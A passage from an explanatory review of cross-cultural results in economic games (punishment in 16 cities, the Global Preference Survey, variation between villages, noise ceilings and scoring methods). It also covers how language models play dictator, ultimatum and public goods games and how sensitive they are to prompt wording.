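| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 | +6.8 |
| Bonn | 9.2 | 14.5 | +5.3 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 | +9.2 |
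| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 | +5.9 |
| Minsk | 10.5 | 12.9 | +2.4 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 | +2.0 |
| Dnipropetrovsk | 10.6 | 10.9 | +0.3 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 | −0.1 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 | +1.7 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 | −0.7 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 | −0.7 |

Without punishment, contributions fell over the ten rounds almost everywhere. With punishment, they held steady or rose, and the gap between the highest and lowest city grew from 6.6 tokens to 12.3. A city's rank without punishment only weakly predicts its rank with punishment (the rank correlation is about 0.3). Melbourne contributed the least without punishment but came eighth with it, while Dnipropetrovsk dropped from second to twelfth.

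### Who punishes the cooperators?

Cities differed only slightly in how their players punished free riders, meaning players who contributed less than the punisher. They differed much more in antisocial punishment, meaning punishment of players who contributed as much as the punisher or more. It was rarest in Boston, Melbourne and Nottingham and harshest in Muscat, Athens and Riyadh. In some cities, it was as severe as the punishment of free riders.

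Cities that used more antisocial punishment contributed less, with a rank correlation of −0.90. Herrmann and colleagues also found that, within a city, groups with more antisocial punishment contributed less over the remaining rounds, even when they had started from the same level. Contributions were higher in groups that punished free riders more.

Part of the explanation is that punishment affected free riders differently across cities. In Boston, low contributors who lost money to punishment usually contributed more in the next round. In cities with a lot of antisocial punishment, they raised their contributions much less or not at all. They had less reason to, since a larger contribution might also be punished. They may also have felt less ashamed, but the experiment did not test this. Punishment significantly raised cooperation in only 11 of the 16 cities, whereas it had always done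 so in earlier experiments of this type in the United States and Western Europe.

Revenge probably accounts for much of the antisocial punishment. Free riders can guess that the people punishing them are the high contributors, and players who had lost more to punishment in one round punished more antisocially in the next. This effect was clearly significant in seven cities. Herrmann and colleagues list several other possible motives:

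- Some players may want to finish ahead of the others, and punishment costs the target more than the punisher.
- Low contributors may resent people whose generosity makes them look bad.
- Some players may punish anyone who departs from what the rest of the group does, in either direction.
- Some may be trying to get a fairly generous player to contribute even more.

The cities also differed before anyone had been punished. In the first round of the punishment game, students contributed less in the cities where students later used the most antisocial punishment. Revenge within the experiment can't explain this, so the students must have arrived with different expectations or habits.

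Herrmann and colleagues looked for possible sources of these differences in two national measures. The first was *norms of civic cooperation*, based on how strongly people in the World Values Survey condemn tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. The second was the *rule of law*, an index that covers crime and people's confidence in the police, the courts and the enforcement of contracts. Antisocial punishment was harsher where civic norms and the rule of law were weaker. Punishment of free riders was harsher where civic norms were stronger, but did not vary significantly with the rule of law.

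This does not show that better courts would make people stop punishing cooperators, because there are only 16 cities and antisocial punishment was also related to individualism and several other national indicators, which are hard to separate from one another. The economist Herbert Gintis suggested a link with democracy, because six of the countries with the least antisocial punishment also score highly for political rights, civil liberties and press freedom. National Geographic's *Punishing slackers and do-gooders* points out that China is an exception, since it scores poorly on these measures and the students in Chengdu rarely punished cooperators.

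Only Switzerland has two cities in the study, Zurich and St. Gallen, and their results were very similar. But the two cities are close together and share a language, and a single pair can't establish that people in different cities of the same country generally play alike.

### Seventy societies

By contrast, the largest comparison of cooperation found very little variation between societies after controlling for ten features of the studies it combined. *Cross-Cultural Variation in Cooperation* (Spadaro, Graf and colleagues, 2022) used 1,506 studies from 70 societies. They came from the Cooperation Databank, a collection of experiments in which people choose between their own interest and their group's.

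The researchers had preregistered 17 hypotheses about institutions, religion, trust, values and environment. None of these factors explained differences in cooperation. Sorting the societies into cultural groups explained no variance, and societies with similar languages or ancestry were hardly more alike in how much they cooperated. A separate analysis of 514 studies from 41 American states led to the same conclusions.

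This can be reconciled with the results from the 16 cities, because most cooperation experiments have no punishment stage, and the differences between cities were much smaller without one. An earlier comparison of students in Japan, Spain, the Netherlands and the United States also found no differences in a public goods game. Contributions without punishment still differed significantly among the 16 cities, but combining studies from many laboratories adds noise that can hide modest differences, even with statistical controls. Most likely, national differences in simple cooperation among strangers exist but are small, and they become large when players can punish one another.

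Most of this evidence comes from students, who may be more alike across countries than other adults. The databank also covers only modern societies with universities, so the finding does not extend to the Machiguenga or the Mapuche.

### The Global Preference Survey

Testing representative samples with real money in dozens of countries would be extremely expensive, so the Global Preference Survey uses questions instead. *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2016) describes the survey, which added 12 questions to the 2012 Gallup World Poll in 76 countries that hold about 90% of the world's population. More than 80,000 people answered, with a median of 1,000 per country.

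To choose the questions, the researchers had people in Germany take part in experiments with real money and answer many possible survey questions. They kept the set that best predicted behavior in the experiments and used the same data to weight each question. They then tested the questions in 22 countries, had translators check each version by translating it back, and scaled the sums of money to each country's median household income. The German data can't show whether the answers also predict behavior in games in other countries.

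| Trait | Questions, with their weights | Share of variation between countries |
|---|---|---|
| Patience | Choices between money today and more in 12 months (0.71); own rating of willingness to wait (0.29) | 13.5% |
| Risk taking | Choices between a sure sum and a gamble (0.47); own rating of willingness to take risks (0.53) | 9.0% |
| Positive reciprocity | Value of a thank-you gift for a helpful stranger (0.52); own rating of willingness to return a favor (0.48) | 12.0% |
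| Negative reciprocity | Own ratings of willingness to take revenge (0.37), punish unfairness to oneself (0.265) and punish unfairness to others (0.265) | 7.0% |
| Altruism | Amount donated from an unexpected €1,000 (0.54); own rating of willingness to give to good causes (0.46) | 12.3% |
| Trust | Belief that other people have only the best intentions (1) | 8.2% |

Five hypothetical choices between money today and money later sort respondents into 32 levels of patience. Respondents who choose the money today are offered a larger delayed sum in the next question, and those who choose to wait are offered a smaller one.

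For each trait, roughly 80% of pairs of countries have significantly different averages. But as the last column shows, between 86% and 93% of the variation is among people in the same country. For altruism, the standard deviation of the country averages is about 0.35 times that of individuals worldwide. If two countries' averages are that far apart and scores within each country follow a bell curve, a random person from the more altruistic country scores higher than a random person from the other only about 60% of the time.

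Some of the variation within countries must be measurement error, because people answer carelessly or would answer differently next week. After looking at evidence on how consistently people answer when asked again, Falk and colleagues think it highly unlikely that error alone explains why differences within countries are larger than differences between them. Countries account for 15.7% of the variation in patience when it is measured by choices about money, but only 7.3% when people rate their own patience, possibly because people compare themselves with those around them. A patient person in a very patient country may feel average.

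Traits that sound related are not always correlated. Countries with high altruism also tend to have high positive reciprocity (a correlation of 0.71), but altruism has almost no relationship with negative reciprocity, the willingness to punish or take revenge. Eight of the ten countries that score highest on negative reciprocity are in Europe. A high score does not by itself imply antisocial punishment, because the trait combines revenge with punishing unfairness to others, and these have opposite effects in the public goods game.

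Personal characteristics also predict some traits more consistently than others. Women are less willing than men to take risks in almost every country, but the relationship between age and patience varies much more across countries.

### What a good predictor should reproduce

The human results set several requirements for anyone, or any model, that predicts how these games turn out in different countries.

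- Average ultimatum offers in most industrial countries should fall at around 40%, with only small differences between them. Predicted rejection rates should vary more than predicted offers.
- In a public goods game without punishment, changing the name of the country should change the forecast only a little. Adding punishment should move the countries further apart and change their order.
- Free riders should receive punishment everywhere. The large differences should be in how often people punish those who contributed as much as they did or more.
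- People in the same country should differ widely. A model that has all Swedes give one amount and all Greeks another fails this test even if it gets both averages right.
- A country that scores high on one trait should not automatically score high on the rest. In particular, generosity should not imply reluctance to punish.
- Forecasts should respond to the rules of the experiment. Switching to the strategy method should raise the predicted rejection rate by more than switching between most pairs of regions does.

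## How reliable are the human results, and how is a prediction scored against them?

When a prediction differs from a published average, either one could be wrong. The field averages come from small samples, often from one or two villages, and critics have asked whether the results would have been different in another village of the same people.

### Twenty-one villages of one people

The anthropologists Shakti Lamba and Ruth Mace studied this question among the Pahari Korwa, a people of central India who still depend on hunting and gathering. Their villages share a language but are separated by forests or hills. For an ultimatum game study published in 2013, Lamba and Mace visited 21 villages and invited 340 people to play, according to Hazlitt's *The Imaginary Standard of Fairness*. According to an account quoted in The Dish's *What's Fair Is Fair* (2014), half was the most common offer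 overall, but some villages offered around 30% and others as much as 70%, and responders rejected only five offers.

Some of that range is due to chance. If half of the 340 players were proposers, each village average comes from about eight offers. If individual offers had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the village averages would span about 20 points even with no real differences among the 21 villages. The actual range is about twice that, so the villages probably differ, but by less than the observed range.

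Lamba and Mace criticized the cross-cultural project in 2011, after running a public goods game for money and another game with salt among the same people. Differences between villages accounted for 4% of the variation in money contributions, which they considered comparable to the 12% accounted for by differences between whole societies in the ultimatum game. They also said that the project had mostly sampled one community per society. If so, an apparent difference between cultures could be a difference between two villages. They concluded that "ecology drives variation in cooperation".

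The field researchers disagreed. In the letter *Culture does account for variation in game behavior*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2012) pointed out that eight of the 15 sites in the first round and 11 of the 16 in the second covered more than one community. In the second round, differences between sites accounted for 23.5% of the variation in ultimatum offers, while differences between communities within a site accounted for only 3%. They also objected to comparing different games. According to the extended online version of the letter, villages accounted for 27% of the variation among the Tsimané in the public goods game but only 13% in the ultimatum game.

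The dispute is also about what causes the differences between villages. In the money game, the amount people gave depended on their age and how many guests they invited to a festival, while behavior in the salt game depended on how many adult sisters a person had and the size of the village. Lamba and Mace had tried dozens of variables, and none predicted behavior in both games. Henrich and colleagues had seen such effects in their own data appear in one group or game and disappear in another, or disappear when researchers tested again years later.

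The reply is convincing about the size of the differences between societies, but village averages within one society can still differ widely. In *Culture sometimes matters*, Gurven, Zanolini and Schniter (2008) ran the same dictator game in nine Tsimané villages, with 20 to 25 dictators in each. Village averages ranged from 28% to 51%. The overall average was 41%, compared with 32% in an earlier round elsewhere among the Tsimané. That 9-point difference is almost as large as the gap between the Tsimané and the Hadza in the first round.

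Gurven and colleagues also had villagers guess how much people gave. The guesses averaged 34%, about 7 points too low. Across the nine villages, the correlation between the average guess and the average gift was about 0.5, judging by their summary table. Local people could therefore predict their village's generosity only roughly.

The problem is worst for people who move around. Hadza in the largest camp offered much more than those in smaller camps, but the two averages come from only 26 and 29 proposers. Later Hadza research, covered in HeritageDaily's *Nomadic hunter-gatherers show that cooperation is flexible, not fixed* (2018), found that people adapt how much they cooperate to their current camp, both within and across years. *Camp stability predicts patterns of hunter–gatherer cooperation* (2016) describes an even more extreme case among the Agta, foragers in the Philippines. In a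 rice-sharing game, 290 people in 18 camps kept 63% of the rice on average, but camp averages ranged from 27% to 100%. Camp membership accounted for 43% of the variation. Camps with stable membership shared far more than those whose members kept changing.

This game used food, and Henrich and colleagues argue that people follow different rules for food than for money. They also agree that villages and camps differ most in the smallest-scale societies, so a single "Hadza" or "Agta" figure is a poor target for a prediction if the researchers know which camp they tested.

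### Differences in procedure

Sample sizes in the first round ranged from 10 offers among the Kazakhs of Mongolia to 117 among the Shona of Zimbabwe. With the same assumed standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error of the average offer (15 divided by the square root of the number of offers) is 4.7 points for the Kazakhs and 1.4 for the Shona. The Kazakh average of 36% could therefore be 9 points too high or too low.

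The procedures also varied, with three researchers explaining the game to large groups and the others to one person at a time. The anthropologist Kim Hill explained it to the Aché by comparing it to situations in their own lives, which may have suggested how to play. In a pilot in Mongolia, some players thought accepting an offer would take money from the experimenter, and others thought they wouldn't be paid. The researchers repeated the explanations and tests until players no longer held these beliefs, then ran the games again.

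Henrich and colleagues report that among Mapuche players who had passed a basic test, those who understood the game better did not play differently. Understanding made no difference among Hadza men either, but Hadza women who learned the game faster offered more. The cause could be understanding itself or something related to it, such as camp size. The researchers found no consistent relationship between offers and how long the experimenter had already spent in the field. They admit that differences between experimenters may still explain some of the differences between groups.

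They also say that changes in procedure make little difference to American students. This is weak evidence that such changes make little difference elsewhere, because people who have never seen an abstract game have more reason to look to the experimenter for hints. Some changes, such as using the strategy method, affect even people who are used to such games.

The second round is a better test for a model because its rules were more uniform. If a test uses first-round data, the prompt should describe the game as it was played. The Lamalera whalers, for example, divided cigarettes, so a prediction of how they would divide money is not a prediction of their result.

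All of these averages are also at least 20 years old. New roads had already brought loggers, traders and settlers into Tsimané territory when Gurven and colleagues visited. A few groups played much the same way in both rounds, but the rounds were only a few years apart, so the similarity is weak evidence of how those groups would play today. A model given a prompt in the present tense is predicting the behavior of people whom the data do not describe.

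### Do the games measure everyday behavior?

Orma players treated the public goods game like a *harambee*, their community collection. Students also respond to what a game resembles. In a 1999 experiment by Pillutla and Chen, which Henrich and colleagues cite, students contributed more when the game was about a social event than about a joint investment, although the payoffs were identical.

But a game can also be unlike anything in the players' lives. Gurven and Winking (2008), in *Collective Action in Action*, compared how much Tsimané players gave in several games with how they shared food, visited others, made and drank beer, worked with others and contributed to a feast. None of these behaviors correlated robustly with giving in the games.

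The field researchers reply that norms depend on context, so the rules for an anonymous cash gift may differ from those for sharing meat. That makes the games harder to predict from descriptions of daily life. Gurven and colleagues report that Tsimané often turn their backs to others when they eat, and that only 5% of households in two villages got help from relatives or neighbors after a misfortune such as illness or crop loss. Someone who knew only this would probably, and wrongly, expect tiny gifts in the dictator game. The games can still test a model despite the lack of correlation, since the aim is to predict what people did in them. But an accurate prediction is no evidence that the model can predict how the Tsimané treat their neighbors.

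### Survey answers and paid choices

The Global Preference Survey has far larger samples, but it asks about imaginary money, and its designers had checked the questions against paid choices only in Germany. *Measuring Economic Preferences with Behavioral Experiments and Surveys Across the Globe* (Kosfeld, Sharafi and colleagues, 2026) repeated that check with 1,932 students in China, Colombia, Iran, Kenya and the United States.

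Students came to the laboratory twice, a week apart. In one session they made paid choices about risk and patience and answered survey questions about how they treat others. In the other they made paid choices that affected others and answered survey questions about risk and patience. The paid test of altruism was a dictator game with a charity as the recipient. The researchers measured negative reciprocity by combining the lowest ultimatum offer a student would accept with how much the student paid to punish a partner who failed to cooperate.

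Most of the survey questions predicted paid choices, but often weakly. The best predictor was usually a hypothetical version of the same game, and students' descriptions of themselves predicted less well. The correlation between self-description and paid choice was 0.28 for altruism and patience, 0.23 for risk taking and positive reciprocity, 0.20 for trust and 0.15 for negative reciprocity. For altruism, even the best pair of questions explained only about 15% of the variation in donations. The relationships were weakest in Kenya for most traits, and were weak for negative reciprocity in most countries.

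Paid choices and self-descriptions also differ in how traits go together. Students who gave more to charity in the paid game tended to trust others more in the paid trust game and to return more to people who trusted them. Their self-descriptions almost never showed this pattern.

Kosfeld and colleagues conclude that paid choices seem to capture differences between countries better, while self-descriptions are better at predicting differences between individuals, such as who smokes or invests in securities. The conclusion about countries is tentative because it rests on comparing results from six countries with a handful of national indices. The advantage of paid choices is clearest for patience, which was higher in more developed countries when measured by paid choices but not when self-rated. Neither measure gave a clear picture for altruism. The conclusion about individuals is also open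 to doubt because the students reported their own smoking and investing, and people who want to look good can do so in both sets of answers.

A test against the Global Preference Survey therefore measures how well a model predicts survey answers. A model could predict those answers well and still be wrong about what people do with real money, particularly when they punish.

### The noise ceiling

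Suppose a model knew exactly how generous each society is. Its predictions would still not match the published averages perfectly, because those averages partly reflect who happened to play and which village the researchers happened to visit. The attenuation formula gives the correlation we should expect to observe:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(*R*ₕ × *R*ₘ)

*R*ₕ is the reliability of the human averages, meaning the share of their variance that comes from real differences between societies. *R*ₘ is the reliability of the model's predictions. If the researcher averages each prediction over hundreds of runs, *R*ₘ is close to 1. The noise ceiling, which is the highest correlation to expect between the predictions and the human averages, is then the square root of *R*ₕ.

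We can estimate *R*ₕ from the variance figures in Henrich and colleagues' letter. Let *S* be the share of variation between societies, *V* the share between communities in the same society, and *I* the share between people in the same community. If *n* people play in each society, spread evenly over *k* communities, then

*R*ₕ = *S* / (*S* + *V*/*k* + *I*/*n*)

For dictator gifts, *S* is 10.5, *V* is 4.5 and *I* is the remaining 85. With 30 players from one community, *R*ₕ is 10.5 / (10.5 + 4.5 + 85/30), or 0.59, and the ceiling is 0.77. A model whose true correlation is 0.8 would then score about 0.61 on average.

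The table applies this formula to all five measures in the letter.

| Measure | Between societies | Between communities | Within communities | Ceiling, 30 players in one community | Ceiling, 30 players in three communities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator gifts | 10.5% | 4.5% | 85.0% | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Ultimatum offers | 23.5% | 3.0% | 73.5% | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Offers with a third-party punisher | 10.0% | 4.3% | 85.7% | 0.76 | 0.84 |
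| Lowest ultimatum offer accepted | 29.5% | 1.8% | 68.7% | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Lowest offer a third party leaves unpunished | 37.9% | 2.8% | 59.3% | 0.94 | 0.96 |

A correlation of 0.7 is therefore close to the ceiling for dictator gifts but well below it for rejections. Visiting more villages can raise the ceiling more than finding more players. For dictator gifts, 30 players from three villages give a slightly higher ceiling than 300 players from one.

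These ceilings are probably too high, because the formula counts every difference between sites as a real difference between societies. If one experimenter made players nervous, that effect becomes part of *S*. Sampling noise hardly matters for a large survey. With 1,000 people per country, and if 12.3% of the variation in altruism lies between countries, the ceiling is above 0.99.

The ceiling is also an average, so a model's correlation can exceed it by luck when there are few societies. It can also exceed the ceiling if the model was trained on the published table, because the model can then reproduce the chance errors along with the real differences. A correlation well above the ceiling is a reason to suspect memorization.

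### Four scores

Judging how good a set of predictions is requires more than one measure. In the formulas below, *h* is the measured average for a society and *m* is the predicted average.

| Score | How to calculate it | Ideal value |
|---|---|---|
| Level error | Average of all *m* minus average of all *h* | 0 |
| Rank correlation | 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*N*³ − *N*), where *d* is the difference between a society's predicted and measured rank and *N* is the number of societies | 1 |
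| Spread ratio between societies | Standard deviation of *m* divided by standard deviation of *h* | 1 |
| Spread ratio within a society | Standard deviation of predicted individual choices divided by that of measured ones | 1 |
| Skill | 1 − Σ(*m* − *h*)² / Σ(*b* − *h*)², where *b* is the global average | 1 |

The level error shows whether the model makes people too generous or too selfish overall. A level error of zero can hide large mistakes that cancel out, so it means little by itself. The rank correlation shows whether the model puts the societies in the right order, and ignores everything else. (This version of the formula assumes that no two societies tie.)

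A spread ratio above 1 means the model exaggerates differences, and a ratio below 1 means it understates them. A model can do one between societies and the other within them. For example, if it predicts that every Machiguenga will offer 15% and every Aché 50%, it exaggerates the difference between the groups but has a spread ratio of zero within each. Some human variation comes from players who misunderstood the game, so a ratio slightly below 1 within a society is not necessarily a fault.

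Skill compares the model's predictions with a baseline that predicts the global average for every society. A skill of 0 means the model does no better than this baseline, and a negative value means it does worse. Noise in the human results also limits skill. If their reliability is 0.59, as in the dictator example, even a model with perfect knowledge of every society would have a skill of only about 0.59.

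### A worked example

The table shows measured average ultimatum offers for six societies from the first round. The predictions from Models A, B and C are invented.

| Society | Measured | Baseline | Model A (invented) | Model B (invented) | Model C (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aché | 48% | 38.5% | 58% | 65% | 41% |
| Orma | 44% | 38.5% | 55% | 52% | 38% |
| Au | 43% | 38.5% | 52% | 50% | 42% |
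| Tsimané | 37% | 38.5% | 50% | 32% | 36% |
| Hadza | 33% | 38.5% | 49% | 22% | 39% |
| Machiguenga | 26% | 38.5% | 45% | 10% | 35% |
| **Level error** | | 0 | +13 points | 0 | 0 |
| **Rank correlation** | | undefined | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| **Spread ratio between societies** | | 0 | 0.57 | 2.55 | 0.34 |
| **Skill** | | 0 | −2.30 | −1.44 | 0.38 |

Model A ranks all six societies correctly but scores far worse than the baseline because it overestimates generosity in every one. Its squared errors add up to 1,088 and the baseline's add up to 329.5, so its skill is 1 − 1,088/329.5, or −2.30. Subtracting 13 points from each prediction would raise its skill to 0.78, but a researcher needs human data to know how much to subtract.

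Model B also gets the order right, and its overall average is correct. It scores worse because it predicts a gap of 55 points between the Aché and the Machiguenga, when the measured gap is 22. The scores don't show whether it exaggerates the gap because it repeats a stereotype.

Model C gets the order partly wrong, placing the Au first and the Hadza third, and is the only one of the three worth using if we need actual numbers. It does well by staying close to the middle. The following equation explains why this works:

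skill = 2*rq* − *q*² − (*L*/*s*)²

*r* is the ordinary correlation between predicted and measured averages, *q* is the spread ratio between societies, and *L* is the level error. *s* is the standard deviation of the measured averages, which is 7.4 points in this example. When there is no level error, skill is positive only if the spread ratio is less than twice the correlation, and it is highest when the two are equal. A model with a correlation of 0.5 therefore scores highest when it predicts differences half as large as the real ones. If it predicts differences of the full size, it only ties with the baseline.

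The baseline has an unfair advantage in this example because it uses the average of the same six societies that the models have to predict. A forecaster could instead use 40.4%, the average across the 75 earlier ultimatum game results, as the baseline. That raises Model C's skill slightly, to 0.42, and leaves the skill of Models A and B well below zero.

Six societies are also too few to show much about how well a model ranks them. A random order would get a rank correlation of 0.6 or higher about one time in eight, so Model C's ordering could easily be luck. A perfect order would come up by chance only one time in 720.

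## How do models play when no culture is named?

Before asking a model to play as a Hadza forager or a student in Athens, a researcher needs to know how it plays when no culture is named. If a model gives away half in every dictator game, we can't infer anything about what it has learned about the Hadza from seeing it give half when it plays as one.

In most tests without a persona, models' answers vary less than people's, and their contributions to a public good do not fall over the rounds as people's do. Generosity depends much more than these two patterns do on the model and the wording of the request.

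Early studies suggested that models play like people but a little more nicely, while later tests cover many more models, some of them far more selfish than people. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) lists fifteen comparisons of models and people in strategic games since 2022. In 2023, Brookins and DeBacker found that GPT-3.5 divided money more fairly than people do in the dictator game. In 2024, Mei and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 cooperated more on average than people who had played on MobLab, an online platform for classroom games.

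### An even split in the dictator game

Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, had eight models play the dictator game: DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3 Haiku, Grok 3 Mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3 70B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mixtral 8x7B. They wrote ten neutral versions of the request and ran each one ten times. Most of the models typically gave half, and when they didn't, they mostly gave more. Grok, Gemini and Llama often gave away most of the money. Only Qwen noticeably tended to keep more for itself.

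People give much less, 28% on average. In July 2025, Wang and colleagues compared four models with human players. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen 2.5 7B gave significantly more than the people did, but Llama 3.1 8B did not.

DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, is a clear exception. It almost always gave nothing in tests that Polachek, Romano and Tonguc reported in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (April 2026).

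The answers are also too uniform. Wang and colleagues measured how much each model's answers varied across five decisions: a dictator gift, an ultimatum offer, the smallest acceptable offer, a public goods contribution and a gamble. Dividing their figures by the human one gives these spread ratios, where 1 is ideal:

- DeepSeek-V3: 0.13
- GPT-4o: 0.23
- Qwen 2.5 7B: 0.48
- Llama 3.1 8B: 0.94

Llama's near-human ratio isn't necessarily a good sign, because random scatter also produces spread. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (June 2026) found that raising the temperature of Qwen 2.5 models scattered their public goods contributions more widely around one typical amount. People differ because they are of different types, such as free riders and cooperators, and no temperature setting reproduced that mix.

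### Ultimatum offers

Models differ much more from one another in the ultimatum game. In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) tested six models with stakes from $10 to $10,000. The model either played for itself ("You have $10 to distribute between yourself and a person") or advised a human player. The responder was either a person or another AI. They ran each combination at least 50 times and asked the model to give a reason with each offer.

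One study sorts the answers into three modes. In "Spock mode" the model keeps nearly everything, in "human mode" it makes the kind of fair offer people make, and in "altruistic mode" it gives away much more than half.

The table shows the average offer over all stakes, followed by estimates for a $10 stake in each situation. The last column shows how many percentage points the offer changes when the stake is ten times larger. The estimates come from Araujo and Uhlig's regression. Three of them are slightly below 0% or above 100%, so the table shows them as 0% or 100%.

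| Model | Average offer | AI to AI | AI to person | Advice: person to AI | Advice: person to person | Tenfold stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 8% | 7% | 18% | 1% | 3% | +0.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23% | 19% | 11% | 34% | 0% | +5.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33% | 37% | 57% | 17% | 53% | −4.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 100% | 80% | 10% | 25% | −5.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 62% | 61% | 76% | 70% | 71% | −5.5 |
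| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% | 71% | 100% | 82% | 83% | −13.9 |

Llama 3.3 70B has the average closest to the human 40%, but only because its high and low offers average out. It gives another AI everything when it plays for itself, tells a person to offer an AI only a tenth, and doesn't offer close to 44% in any of the four situations. A mode therefore describes a model in a particular situation, because the same model can be selfish in one prompt and altruistic in another.

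It isn't obvious which column to compare with human experiments. Human proposers keep what they earn, whereas a model playing for itself loses nothing by giving away $10. When a model advises a person, the offer affects that person's earnings, but the model is giving advice rather than making its own choice, and people may also advise others to offer less than they would offer in their own games.

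Even so, some differences between models hold in every column. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.2 3B always offer more than half at this stake, and GPT-5 mini always offers less than a fifth.

### Do models offer more when the other player can refuse?

People offer more in the ultimatum game, where their offer can be rejected, than they give in the dictator game. Polachek and colleagues tested whether ten models do the same. They used the instructions from a 2011 experiment by Andersen and colleagues in villages in northeast India, changing them as little as possible for the dictator game, and ran every condition 150 times.

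Only five of the ten models generally offered more when the other player could refuse: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. The other five (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Kimi K1.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) offered more when the other player could not refuse. Polachek and colleagues conclude that these five fail to distinguish between the two games. A preference for even splits would lead to the same offer in both games, so it cannot explain why these models offered less when the other player could refuse. But the difference could also be a reaction to small changes in wording, such as "receiver" instead of "responder".

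DeepSeek-R1 played strategically, more like the selfish player of game theory than a typical person. Its most common offer in the ultimatum game was one rupee, though it often offered more, and its written reasoning covers how little it can offer without being rejected.

The villagers played for stakes of 20 to 20,000 rupees, or about 1.6 to 1,600 hours of local wages, and offered a smaller share as the stake grew. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the only model whose offers fell steadily as the stake grew, and it offered far less than the villagers did. GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 offered more than the villagers. This is partly because the original experiment's instructions deliberately encouraged low offers so that the researchers could see how responders reacted to them. The instructions apparently influenced the villagers but not these four models.

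Nearly every model offered less when told that it already had 493 rupees, while earlier earnings made no significant difference to the villagers' offers. Asking for human-like decisions in the prompt raised the offers of seven models. Two of these, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were already offering more than the villagers, so the increase moved them further from the human data.

### Which offers do models refuse?

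People often refuse very low offers, but in Wang and colleagues' tests GPT-4o was willing to accept $1 out of $100 in all 100 runs. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B also set lower minimums than the human players, while DeepSeek-V3 did not.

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, August 2026) tested which offers models accept, rather than asking them for a minimum. It presented twelve small open-weight models with nine fixed offers between 10 and 50 points out of 100. The results varied widely. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, while Qwen 1.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B rejected nearly all of them, even though the highest was an even split. Qwen 2.5 7B and 14B switched from rejecting to accepting at 33 points, which is fairly close to what people do.

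A model may reject low offers at a humanlike threshold because it weighs the payoffs or because it repeats a familiar number. To test which, Bin Tareaf changed the rules so that a responder received 40 points for rejecting an offer. To maximize points, a responder should then reject any offer below 40. Of the twelve models, only a small version of DeepSeek-R1 did so consistently, and it was the only one specially trained in reasoning. Qwen 2.5 14B instead began accepting offers of 10. Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, losing a few points each time. Researchers often put the human threshold at around a third of the total, so Qwen3-32B was probably reproducing that figure instead of comparing the payoffs.

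An average rejection rate doesn't show any of this. A model that accepts every offer looks rational in the ordinary game, where accepting always earns points. But Qwen3-8B kept accepting 10 points even when rejecting would have earned it 40.

### How much does the wording matter?

The answer format alone can change a model's choice. When Wang and colleagues had their four models pick an amount from a list instead of naming one, 11 of 20 results (55%) changed significantly. Personas that specified a gender, age, level of education, ethnicity or occupation changed about 36% of results, so the answer format mattered at least as much as the persona.

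Llama 3 70B was very generous in Einwiller and colleagues' open-ended game but tended to be selfish in Horton and colleagues' choices between two fixed divisions.

Einwiller and colleagues also varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. Short prompts such as "You are a helpful assistant" made little difference to most models. A long one written for DeepSeek's chatbot made DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini more generous, while one written for Claude had no significant effect. Gemini was especially erratic. It gave much more when the prompt used "BTC" instead of "Bitcoin" for the currency, and it became more generous as the sum grew, whereas people become less generous.

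Some of this sensitivity is reasonable, since a prompt that describes a selfish player should change the model's choices. Bin Tareaf therefore separated changes in content from changes in form. Changes in content, such as a moral framing or a different group size, significantly affected behavior in 56 of 111 comparisons. Changes in form, such as presenting the same information as a table, did so in only 8 of 71.

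Those few effects could be huge, however. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate. They do better if both cooperate than if neither does, but each earns more by not cooperating. Reversing the order of the two options lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points. Asking Qwen3-8B to reason step by step before choosing lowered its rate by 99 points.

This last result makes studies hard to compare, because they differ in whether they let a model explain its answer. Araujo and Uhlig asked for a reason, while the prompts in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) allow only a whole number. This difference alone could easily produce conflicting results for the same model.

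There is also no simple rule for correcting such effects. In *Can Machines Think Like Humans*, Ma (2026) varied personas and wording in dictator games run in 2024. The models' resemblance to people varied by model and prompt with no clear pattern, and giving a model a human identity was not enough to make it play like a person.

### Contributions over ten rounds

People typically contribute about half of their money in the first round and less in later rounds. Most models match people's contributions in the first round but not those in later rounds.

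Bin Tareaf had groups of four copies of the same model play ten rounds, with the same endowment and return as in the 16-city experiment. The table shows each model's average contribution as a share of the endowment and its average ultimatum offer. The human figures are the benchmarks Bin Tareaf used.

| Model | Ultimatum offer | Contribution, round 1 | Contribution, round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 50% | 15% |
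| Qwen3-32B | 49% | 15% | 0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Qwen3-8B | 22% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-4B | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 40% | 57% | 79% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60% | 40% | 48% |
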